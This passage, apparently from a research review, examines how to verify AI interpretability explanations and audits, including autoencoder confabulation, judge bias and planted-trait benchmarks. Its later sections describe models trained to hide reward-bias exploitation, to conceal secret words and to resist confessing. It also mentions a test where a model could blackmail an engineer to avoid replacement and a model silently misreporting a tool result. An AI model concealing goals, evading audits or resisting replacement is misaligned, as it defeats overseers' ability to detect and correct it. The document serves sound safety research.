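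Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) have since narrowed some of these gaps in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They retrained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B with the ordinary warm start, and used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. As FVE rose, so did an index that combined unsupported claims with writing defects (correlation 0.78 to 0.96). They also tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and found that 76% to 93% of the claims were contradicted or unsupported by the source text.

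A model that saw only one of these explanations could still pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One of Lek and colleagues' examples suggests how both findings can be true. The source text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the singer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveyed that the text was giving somebody's real name, but the names it included were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

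Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for their Claude autoencoders, so the increase may depend on the model, the training or the judge. But none of these studies found that ordinary reconstruction training after an ordinary warm start made the claims more accurate.

### What a good score is worth

Suppose a colleague sends a researcher an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B that had either the ordinary warm start or the false one. She considers both equally likely and decides to trust the autoencoder if its FVE is at least 0.65. Zhang and Turner's results were 0.70 with the ordinary warm start and 0.68 with the false one. Two runs can't establish how much final scores vary, so this example assumes a standard deviation of 0.02 around each result. An autoencoder with the ordinary warm start would then pass about 99% of the time, and one with the false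 warm start about 93%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a pass raises her confidence that the warm start was ordinary from 0.50 to 0.52.

A threshold of 0.69 would give a ratio of about 2.2. But she could choose that threshold only if she knew what scores to expect, which depend on more than the warm start. Anthropic's autoencoder for the same model reached 0.75 with five times as many documents, and a false one with that much data might also score above 0.69.

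Even this calculation makes the score look more useful than it is, because the better of her two candidates is right about only 7.6% of its claims. The experiment didn't include a mostly truthful autoencoder, so it can't show whether one would score much higher. Other comparisons give little reason to expect that. Someone who used FVE to choose between the versions from the start and end of the control run would have picked the less truthful one. Zhang and Turner also point out that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 autoencoder had a lower FVE (0.61) than theirs, although 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were plausible.

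The same score is very strong evidence that the explanations are not useless. If a verbalizer wrote only the sentence about Carthage, the reconstructor could do no better than guess the average activation, and the FVE would be about 0. An FVE of 0.68 practically rules this out, so the text carries a good deal of information about the activation, at least for the reconstructor.

FVE is also an imperfect measure of information. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations that point up, down, left and right. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two of them. But the average of left and right is zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

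Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation and rewards the verbalizer for text that helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "up" or "right", the word "horizontal" now helps. With this reward, 61% to 73% of claims were unsupported or contradicted at the end of training on the three models, compared with 78% to 84% for ordinary reconstruction. But Flow-NLA still rewards the verbalizer for false claims that help the reconstructor.

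### True accounts and their close rivals

Readers of explanations need to decide whether a particular claim about the model is true, and rarely need to reconstruct an activation. Denamganaï tested whether an autoencoder's explanations help with such decisions, using 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true descriptions, then made up to eight false versions of each by changing one or two claims. A judge then read the autoencoder's explanation and chose the description that the explanation supported.

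Some rival descriptions look wrong even without an explanation, so Denamganaï also measured a baseline by giving the judge explanations of the wrong conversations. The "gain" is the improvement over that baseline with the right explanation, as a share of the largest improvement possible. If the judge ranked the true description above 56% of its rivals with the wrong explanation and above 61.5% with the right one, the gain would be about 12%.

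That gain was for Qwen, and Gemma's was about 25%. When the judge read the conversation instead of the explanation, the gain was between 92% and 100%. The explanations were much more useful for telling conversations apart. When the rivals were true descriptions of other conversations, methods that used Qwen's explanations or activations had gains of 58% to 74%. This fits the training objective, which rewards a verbalizer for identifying an activation but not for ruling out a false account of it.

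Anyone with the conversation can check these descriptions without an autoencoder. Denamganaï therefore added a question that the conversation does not answer, which was whether the subject model chose its answer to a multiple-choice question because of a hint in the prompt. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A simple classifier could detect this from both models' activations, but the autoencoders' explanations never mentioned the hint.

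## Do interpretability agents and judge models give independent verdicts?

A research agent can run experiments by itself, such as rerunning the subject model without a hint. It forms hypotheses about a component, tests them with software tools and revises them when the results contradict them, instead of summarising twenty texts that someone else chose. This should make its explanations depend less on first impressions. But someone still has to decide whether the final explanation is right, and researchers often leave that to another language model.

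### An agent that runs experiments

Haklay and colleagues built their agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out one task. Most of the components in these circuits were attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. The best-known circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences such as "After Mary and John sat down, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

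The agent received a list of the circuit's components and 20 example sentences, and it studied one component at a time. Its tools showed which words an attention head attends to and which next words the head's output makes more likely. Another tool, activation patching, replaced a head's output with its output on a different sentence to test whether the head affects the model's prediction.

In each round, the agent analysed the latest results, wrote down several hypotheses and chose experiments to tell them apart. One head attended to "Mary" in sentences like the one above. The agent tested this head on sentences that weren't about giving, such as "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", and on sentences about companies. It concluded that the head finds the person who isn't performing the action, but only for human names. The agent used an average of 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls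 per component. Claude then sorted the components into groups with similar roles.

For comparison, Haklay and colleagues ran a one-shot version, in which the same model received a fixed set of results from the same tools and wrote its explanation in a single pass.

The answer key came from six circuit analyses that human researchers had already published. Each analysis sorted between 8 and 64 components into groups and described what each group does. GPT-5, the judge, read an explanation from the agent and chose the human description that fitted it best. The explanation counted as correct if that description belonged to the component's own group. The agent and the one-shot version both came fairly close to the experts, but the agent did no better overall. The scores are also slightly inflated, because one circuit had only two descriptions to choose from, so a random choice would have been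 right half the time.

### Doubtful answers and remembered ones

Some of the experts' answers were doubtful. One published analysis calls a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", which means it attends to the token before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 ordinary texts, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. Another circuit tracks which object is in which box, and its published analysis lists 40 heads as fetching the right object. One of them attended most strongly to that object in only 2% of 500 examples. An agent that described such a head accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the experts.

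The scores also don't measure how the agent reached its answer, so a lucky guess scores as well as a careful series of experiments. This may be one reason the agent and the one-shot version looked equally good.

The most serious problem was that the models remembered published findings. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude, without tools or web access, what it knew about the circuit that completes "Mary". It named the 2022 paper that first described the circuit and listed at least 16 of the 18 heads by number under their published roles. GPT-5 also recalled parts of the circuit, with more mistakes. This wasn't obvious from the agent's work, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's vocabulary, and still got some heads wrong. Claude said it didn't know of any published findings about the circuit that tracks boxes, but from one example sentence it guessed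 a mechanism broadly similar to the published one.

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments at all, they corrupted the results. They mixed each tool's true output with a shuffled copy of the same numbers:

(1 − *α*) × true result + *α* × shuffled result

Accuracy on the "Mary" circuit hardly changed until *α* passed 0.7, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that the evidence mattered, because an agent that only recited the paper would have done just as well when given nonsense as evidence.

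The results below 0.7 are harder to interpret. If a head gives 0.87 of its attention to the right name, then at *α* = 0.7 the name keeps about 0.26 and a random word gets about 0.61. This would be misleading in a single sentence, but over ten sentences the random word keeps changing and the right name does not, so a good analyst could still see the pattern. An agent that partly remembered the answer would also do well. The experiment also can't show how much memory contributes when the results are clean, because memory and evidence then support the same answer.

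### One source for three verdicts

The agent, the judge and the answer key for the "Mary" circuit share a source. The answer key is the 2022 paper, and Claude and GPT-5 both learned about the circuit in training, from that paper or from texts based on it. If the paper had misdescribed a head, all three could repeat the mistake and still agree. The judge might also be able to grade an explanation without reading it properly. The agent's published conclusion about one head begins with the head's number, "Layer 9, Head 9", and a judge that remembers the circuit could match that number to the head's role.

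The descriptions in the paper may still be true, since people ran experiments to establish them. But an agent that produces matching descriptions may be remembering the paper, so the match is weak evidence that the agent is skilled. Researchers want to use agents on circuits that nobody has analysed, where there is no published description to remember.

Suppose a skilled agent matches the published role for 80% of heads, and an unskilled one for 30%. Each match then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in favour of skill, and ten independent matches multiply the odds that the agent is skilled by about 18,000. If the unskilled agent remembers enough of the paper to match 75% of heads, the ratio falls to about 1.07, and the same ten matches don't even double the odds.

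### Swapping similar heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs neither a judge nor published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly change the model's predictions. For every pair of heads in a circuit, they swapped the weights that determine where the heads attend and, separately, the weights that determine what information the heads pass on. They measured how much each swap changed the model's predictions over 40 examples, and took the average of the two changes as the distance between the heads.

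A good grouping puts heads together if they are close by this measure. If *a* is a head's average distance to the others in its group, and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The score for a grouping is the average over its heads. It is at most 1, and a negative score means that heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

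| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average (best run) | One-shot, average (best run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary", GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| "Mary", Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

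The sixth circuit is missing, presumably because all its attention heads belong to one group. Both systems beat random grouping on every circuit, but their average scores were usually well below the experts'. Some of their best runs beat the experts, though each was selected from fifteen attempts.

This check is independent because the score depends on how the subject model behaves after a swap, not on the judgments of Claude, GPT-5 or the experts. But it only tests which heads belong together. A system could group the heads perfectly and describe every group wrongly without lowering its score, just as an autoencoder's score stays high when its explanations are consistently false. Two heads that barely affect the model will also look alike, because swapping them changes little. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and say it does not solve all the problems they found.

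### Circuits with no paper to remember

Another way to rule out memory is to use circuits that no paper has explained. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small transformers that earlier researchers had built from short programs, in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* One computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The program determines what each component does, so the answer key does not depend on anyone's interpretation. The team left out the versions of the "Mary" circuit because an agent might remember it.

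The agent examines a component, proposes a role for it and tests the proposal by changing the component's activations. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again, with up to three proposals per component. It then gives each of the 163 components one of five role tags, describes the role in words and says what the whole circuit does. The most common tag applies to 72 components, so always choosing it would be right 44% of the time.

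| Model behind the agent | Correct tags | Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct account of the whole task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the role descriptions and the accounts of the task, although both were also among the models being tested. Each accepted slightly more of its own accounts than the other judge did. GPT-5.4 accepted 73% of its own, compared with Gemini's 67%, and Gemini accepted 90% of its own, compared with GPT-5.4's 85%. Khan and colleagues therefore kept the lower of the two scores for each answer. This limits favouritism, but it doesn't help when both judges miss the same mistake, as models often do. However, the scores agreed well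 with those of human raters on a sample. The judges also had an easier task than deciding whether a label is true, since they only had to compare the agent's answer with a correct one.

The benchmark results confirm that a good answer is weak evidence of a good method. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the Gemini agent still described 69% of the tasks correctly, down from 83%. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without telling it what procedure to follow. It described as many tasks correctly as their own agent did with the same underlying model, but it ran a causal test on only 15 of the circuits. It relied on observation alone for 12, and for the other four it guessed from the examples without loading the subject model.

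This difference in method may matter more on a natural circuit. Khan and colleagues also tested the agents on ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or seems to use, to add three numbers. The researchers worked out the components' roles through their own experiments, and human raters marked the agents' answers. Claude's agent got eight roles right and none completely wrong. Gemini's agent, which had scored highest on the judged measures, got one right and seven wrong, often because it assumed that a component whose activity matched the answer must have helped to produce it. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, but the reversal suggests that success on small artificial circuits may not carry over to natural ones.

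Claude's agent also revised an explanation after testing it. It first proposed that one head was the main carrier of the third number, but accuracy did not fall when it switched that head off. It then proposed that the head was a backup and switched it off together with the main carriers. Accuracy fell further than it did with only the main carriers off.

It is harder to tell whether revision helps when the agent writes most of the tests and does most of the scoring. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* compared one-shot labels with up to four revisions of each. The agent wrote the test prompts, and four of the seven measures used to rank the labels relied on a language model's judgement. A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But with four revisions competing against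 one original, a revision would rank first about 80% of the time by chance. For Claude, that would be 48 of the 60 features, and the actual number was 50. Revising the label that had missed informal French did improve it, but these win rates don't show that revision usually helps.

### Labels that come from other labels

A shared source can also enter during training. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained explainers to answer three kinds of question about a subject model: what a feature responds to, how the output changes when researchers replace an activation, and how a multiple-choice answer changes when they remove a hint. Training an explainer required thousands of correct answers, which they took from existing interpretability methods.

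For activations and hints, they got the answers by running the subject model with and without the change. For features, they used labels from Neuronpedia, which language models had written. The chain behind a score for feature labels looks like this:

1. A language model reads a feature's strongest examples and writes a label.
2. Researchers train the explainer to produce such labels from the feature's direction alone.
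3. The explainer labels features it has not seen before.
4. GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, compares the new labels with the Neuronpedia ones.

The subject model's activations are used at step 1, but the judge at step 4 only compares one label with another. If the first model had wrongly labeled the feature for questions to "you" as "requests for medical advice", an explainer that gave the same label would get full marks.

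Li, Guo and colleagues examined 100 explanations that the judge had scored zero. They attributed about 44% of these zeros to poor Neuronpedia labels, 18% to features that fire too rarely to describe well, 11% to the judge and 27% to mistakes by the explainer. In one case of a poor label, the feature fires on phrases like "rather than" and "not". The explainer correctly wrote that it marks comparisons or contrasts, but the Neuronpedia label was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes".

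They conclude that the automatic scores may underestimate the explainer. That may be so, but they examined only explanations that the judge scored zero. If the explainer had repeated a false Neuronpedia label, the judge would have given the explanation a high score, so the case would not have been in the sample.

The example also shows that an explainer can improve on the labels it was trained on. In Li, Guo and colleagues' simulation test, the explainer's labels averaged 0.451, compared with 0.433 for the Neuronpedia labels. An explainer can't easily learn mistakes that follow no pattern, so it learns what the good labels have in common. But it can learn a recurring mistake, such as naming a topic whenever a feature tracks grammar. The scorer isn't fully independent of the Neuronpedia labels either, since its training also used them.

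Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, found a larger improvement on one test. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which converts a feature's direction into a form the model can describe. To test a label, they had a model write texts that fitted it and checked whether the feature fired at all. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, labels generated with the adapter passed 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the labels used to train it.

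With an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 59% and 51%. Rewording the original labels raised their score from 51% to 56%, so part of the gain may come from having several different attempts. On detection, the best adapter only tied with the original labels.

Pepper and colleagues also found that about 85% of the adapter's improvement in predicting the training labels came from one fixed vector, which is the same for every feature and so can't contain information about any particular one. The vector may help the model read the feature's own direction, which does contain that information, but it may also just teach the model the usual style of such labels. An explainer can therefore get much better at predicting its training labels without learning much about the features. The test with new texts is better evidence, because the feature either fires on a text or doesn't.

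### Does a model explain itself best?

Li, Guo and colleagues also asked whether a model has privileged access to itself, that is, whether it can learn to explain its own computations better than other models can. They trained several models to explain Llama-3.1-8B. The judge's scores measure agreement with the Neuronpedia labels, and the other columns give the correlation between predicted and real activations, multiplied by 100.

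| Explainer | Judge's score | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |

The 70-billion-parameter model is much more capable, but it did far worse on whole activations, even after extra training to translate the small model's activations into its own. On features, its score from the judge was only slightly lower, and its other score was level. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the subject model, did as well as the subject model. In a further experiment on Gemma-2-9B, a version trained to follow instructions scored 57% and the original 43%, even though the original was the subject.

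The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, so a closely related model can have it too. Li, Guo and colleagues found that an explainer generally performed better when its activations were more similar to those of the model it explained. Li and colleagues, a different team, reported a consistent result for tools that put activations into words. A Ministral model trained to read Llama's activations answered between 0% and 20% of questions correctly, depending on the type of question, while a Llama model trained in the same way answered between 41% and 84% correctly.

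So the models best able to read a subject model's activations are also the ones most likely to share its blind spots.

Whether privileged access is evidence of reliability depends on where the targets came from. For feature labels, a higher score from the judge means closer agreement with labels that another model wrote. Correlations with real activations are better evidence, but by that measure the subject model does no better than the larger model on features.

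For the questions about changes to the model, the targets are measurements, so better agreement with them does mean greater accuracy. Qwen3-8B exactly predicted the effect of replacing one of its own activations 64% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for Qwen3-8B 54% of the time. For the effect of removing a hint, the figures were 83% and 58%.

Even so, the accuracy may not come from introspection. When Li, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen without showing it the replacement activation, it still predicted 60% of the effects correctly, more than Llama did with the activation. A copy of Qwen that reads the same text can probably predict much of what Qwen would say. This knowledge about the subject model is useful, but most of it doesn't depend on reading the activation.

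An explainer can outperform another model and still be unreliable, as Qwen was when it got 36% of the replacements wrong. Li, Guo and colleagues write that people who use such explanations when the stakes are high must always check them with more rigorous methods.

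## Which checks do not depend on the explainer, and what do they assume?

Checking an explainer requires evidence that could contradict it. Researchers can compare its predictions about when a feature fires with real activations, but that doesn't settle whether a model suspects it is being tested or has a hidden motive. They have tried several other checks, each of which makes its own assumptions.

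### Planting the answer

One check is to plant something in the subject model and see whether the explainer finds it. Whoever planted it already knows the answer, so they don't have to ask the explainer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately misaligned. Those researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the motive behind such behavior.

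Anthropic reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any of the training data. Agents without the autoencoder found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

The result shows that an explainer can reveal a fact the auditor did not know. It doesn't show that the explainer read the fact from an activation, because the autoencoder started as a copy of the misaligned model and may itself have remembered the Oxford study. The researchers also had help that a real auditor would lack, because they trained the autoencoder at a layer where an earlier study had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth used for the main evaluations, often mentioned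 individual habits but not the motive.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids the problem of memory. It applied explainers trained on four ordinary models to copies of those models trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. Although the explainers were never trained on these copies, their explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. An explainer might still guess "moon" from hints about tides and craters, so the test assumes that the hints don't give the word away.

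Researchers can also add a concept directly to the activations, without having to mention it in the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this with 58 concepts in Qwen3-8B. They added each concept at layer 12, but their standard autoencoder had been trained to read layer 24. It named the concepts more reliably when they gave it activations from layer 12 or 18. An explainer can therefore miss something that is present in the model because it reads the wrong layer. The test assumes that an added concept resembles one the model would form on its own.

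Some of their other tests use facts that nobody had to plant. They asked Qwen to infer a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen did better from the autoencoder's explanations than from the text itself. The explanations therefore pass a control that many explainers fail, although Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text than Qwen did from either source.

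Tests like these can also contradict the reconstruction score. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations became less useful for dating books as training went on, even though the reconstructions kept improving. The same happened with explanations of how Qwen solved mathematics problems.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, shows how much depends on how the trait was planted. It contains 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess, using one of two methods. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

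With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another language model to write many varied openings for the subject model to continue, without looking inside the subject model. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but made results slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. The benchmark tests a tool and an agent together, so a low score may mean that the agent ignored a good clue. For instance, sparse autoencoder features pointed one agent to competitive programming problems, but the agent never discovered that the model was cheating on test cases.

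### Editing an explanation

If an explanation correctly describes something that drives the model's behaviour, changing that thing should change the behaviour in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended "had to grab it". The explanation at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They tested this in three steps:

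1. They edited the explanation so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese".
2. They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations and took the difference.
3. They added this difference to the model's real activation at the end of the line and let the model continue.

The model changed its rhyme as predicted about half the time, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

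An edit like this can expose an explainer that is consistently wrong. For example, the imaginary verbalizer writes "a cake recipe" for every medical question and "a football report" for every misspelt text. If a researcher changed "a cake recipe" to "a football report", the subject model would drift towards misspelt text rather than football, and she would see that the verbalizer's words didn't have their usual meanings.

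The test is weaker as evidence about what the model was doing before the edit. Pushing any model towards "mouse" may make it write "mouse", whether or not it had been planning "rabbit". The researchers designed another experiment to address this. They told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would be rewarded, then asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and converted the edit into a change to the activations, as before. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change to the activations. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

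Interventions can also produce misleading evidence. One tool in *AuditBench* pushed models towards honesty, using the difference between their activations on honest and dishonest answers. The models often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. The agent identified the real behaviour in 22.3% of runs, compared with 35.5% without the tool. A causal test therefore assumes that the intervention reveals or changes an existing state rather than creating a new one.

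### Pushing a suspicion up or down

Researchers can't directly check whether Claude suspects that it is being tested, but they can change the situation in ways that should make it more or less suspicious and see whether the explanations change accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by comparing safety and capability tests with real use, rewriting test prompts to look more realistic, and adding or subtracting an activation direction associated with being tested.

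For each transcript, a language model graded explanations from 50 random points in the evaluated model's response. The transcript counted as suspicious if even one explanation referred to a test. Changing the activations raised or lowered the share of suspicious transcripts as expected. With the more realistic prompts, the share fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. It exceeded 5% on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten the evaluated model never voiced any suspicion.

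Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. This shows that the grader reads explanations much as they do, but it does not show whether the explanations are true. Even 97% agreement leaves room for many wrongly flagged transcripts, because the grader judges fifty explanations in each one. If it wrongly flagged 1% of explanations, independently of one another, it would flag about 40% of transcripts in which nothing was suspicious.

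The comparison with real use is better evidence about false alarms. Anthropic reports that the measure flagged less than 1% of ordinary Claude conversations, compared with 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark. False alarms must therefore be very rare on ordinary conversations, but they could still be common on text that looks like a test, because a model might recognise the style of a benchmark without suspecting that anyone is testing it. The researchers found it hard to separate explanations that refer to a test from those that merely describe the format of a task, and one they counted as suspicious reads "Consistent with swebench task format".

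Šekrst and Geld accept that the manipulations show that "some state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment". That seems right, but it doesn't establish that the model believes it is being tested. Rewriting an examination question as a message from a chemist changes both how suspicious the model should be and how much the text resembles an examination, so the measure would fall even if the autoencoder detected only the resemblance. Changing the activations instead of the prompt avoids this problem, but the added direction may introduce the idea of a test without making the model believe it is being tested.

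In one evaluation, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It sometimes said openly that it suspected a test, so its suspicion was known without the autoencoder. The autoencoder detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it, partly because 50 points cover little of a long response. But even explanations taken right next to the model's statement did not mention the suspicion. The researchers advise using the measure to compare situations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

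### Looking outside the model

Explanations sometimes imply things that researchers can check in records the explainer did not produce. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian, Korean or another language. The explanations suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. In one conversation, the explanations mentioned Russian before the user had written "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

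This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data, which they later found. Someone had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. These faulty examples exist regardless of what the autoencoder wrote, so they are good evidence for the researchers' hypothesis about where the behaviour came from. They are weaker evidence for the explanations, because an engineer who saw a model answer English questions in Russian might look for translation errors without seeing any explanation. To judge how much credit to give the explainer, we would also need to know how many of its suggestions did not lead to a finding, and a report of successful cases leaves those out.

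A different interpretability method can also check an explanation. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but the model reported its own answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance. The researchers then traced which sparse autoencoder features influenced the reply and found that features for numbers ending in 91 had been active before the tool ran. This check assumes that the feature labels are correct.

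People can also read a sample of explanations themselves. This works well if they look at new evidence, but the texts that misled the explainer can mislead them too. Human grading can also be slightly circular. Two Anthropic researchers graded 22 audit reports and adjusted the automatic grader's instructions until it agreed with them, so its agreement on those reports can't show how well it would do on others.

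### From planted traits to natural ones

Researchers plant traits because they want to know how well an explainer would find traits that nobody planted. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The explainer found a certain share of the planted traits.
2. Traits that arise in ordinary training are about as easy to find.
3. Therefore, the explainer would find about the same share of those.

This argument is not circular, because people can check the first premise against what they planted and don't have to rely on the explainer for the second. But the second premise is a generalisation about models and may be false. Researchers also have to generalise when they check explanations of causes and suspicions, since they test a few convenient cases and then trust the explainer on others.

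Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested the premise almost directly. They studied 33 models, some their own and some from other researchers, that had been given extra training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model on unrelated web pages and compared its activations on the first few words with those of the same model before the extra training. The difference alone was often enough to reveal the subject. When they added this difference to the model's activations in ordinary conversations, the model produced text like the data used in the extra training. For example, a model asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist wrote something like a baking manual.

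An agent with this information identified the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent without it that could send each model 50 prompts identified the subject for 39%. When the researchers mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent's average grade rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for finding only the general subject. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. An explainer could therefore do very well on narrowly trained models and badly on the models people use.

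The easier traces were partly a sign of overfitting, and the mixed training sometimes taught the false facts less well, so some failures may have occurred because there was less to find. Even so, *AuditBench* found a similar pattern. Success averaged 51.3% across all tools on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had been trained harder not to confess. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group future models will resemble, and warn that all their models may be easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour developed less directly.

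The difference matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden trait, and her method never raises a false alarm. If the method detects 51.3% of such traits, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5%. If it detects only 22.2%, the probability falls to about 8%.

Real audits are also harder to score. In *AuditBench*, the agent could make ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. When a trait is planted, a grader given the answer can pick out the correct guess. An auditor of an ordinary model would need further tests to tell which of its ten guesses was correct.

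An explainer with aims of its own might also do well only on cases where it expects someone to check.

### How many labels must someone verify?

For ordinary labels, researchers can avoid most of this extrapolation by testing a random sample of the labels they intend to use. This takes someone's time. Having a judge do most of the testing and using a few verified labels to correct its mistakes can save only a little of that time when the judge is no better than the model it grades, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*.

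Let *s* be 1 if a label is true and 0 if it is false, and let *s̃* be 1 if the judge accepts the label and 0 if it doesn't. The researcher verifies *n* labels and collects the judge's verdicts on those and on *N* others. She can then estimate the explainer's accuracy as

(average of *s̃* over the *N* labels) + (average of *s* − *s̃* over the *n* labels)

The first part is cheap but may be biased, and the second corrects the bias. If the judge accepts 90% of labels, but on the verified ones it accepts 15 percentage points too many, the estimate is 75%. The correction is itself uncertain, because it comes from only *n* labels. Dorner and colleagues show that even the best unbiased method of this kind, with unlimited verdicts from the judge, can make each verified label worth at most

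1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

labels, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They then prove that *ρ*² can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the explainer. The judge can therefore at best halve the number of labels someone has to verify.

The saving is often smaller. In the earlier example, roughly 75% of the 200 labels that someone checked by hand were true. Suppose the judge is also right about 75% of labels. The formula gives the following numbers for the same precision:

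| How the judge behaves | True labels accepted | False labels rejected | Labels to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 200 |
| Equally good at both | 75% | 75% | 160 |
| Never accepts a false label | 67% | 100% | 133 |

All three judges have the same overall accuracy, but the one that accepts everything saves no work, so high accuracy is not enough to make a judge useful. For an explainer that is right 75% of the time, 133 is the best possible result under these conditions. The saving approaches one half only as the explainer becomes nearly perfect.

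In experiments with language models answering test questions, Dorner and colleagues found that the saving stayed below half except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge express degrees of confidence increased the saving, but it was still below half when the judge graded a stronger model. The limit also applies to human graders who are less accurate than the model they grade.

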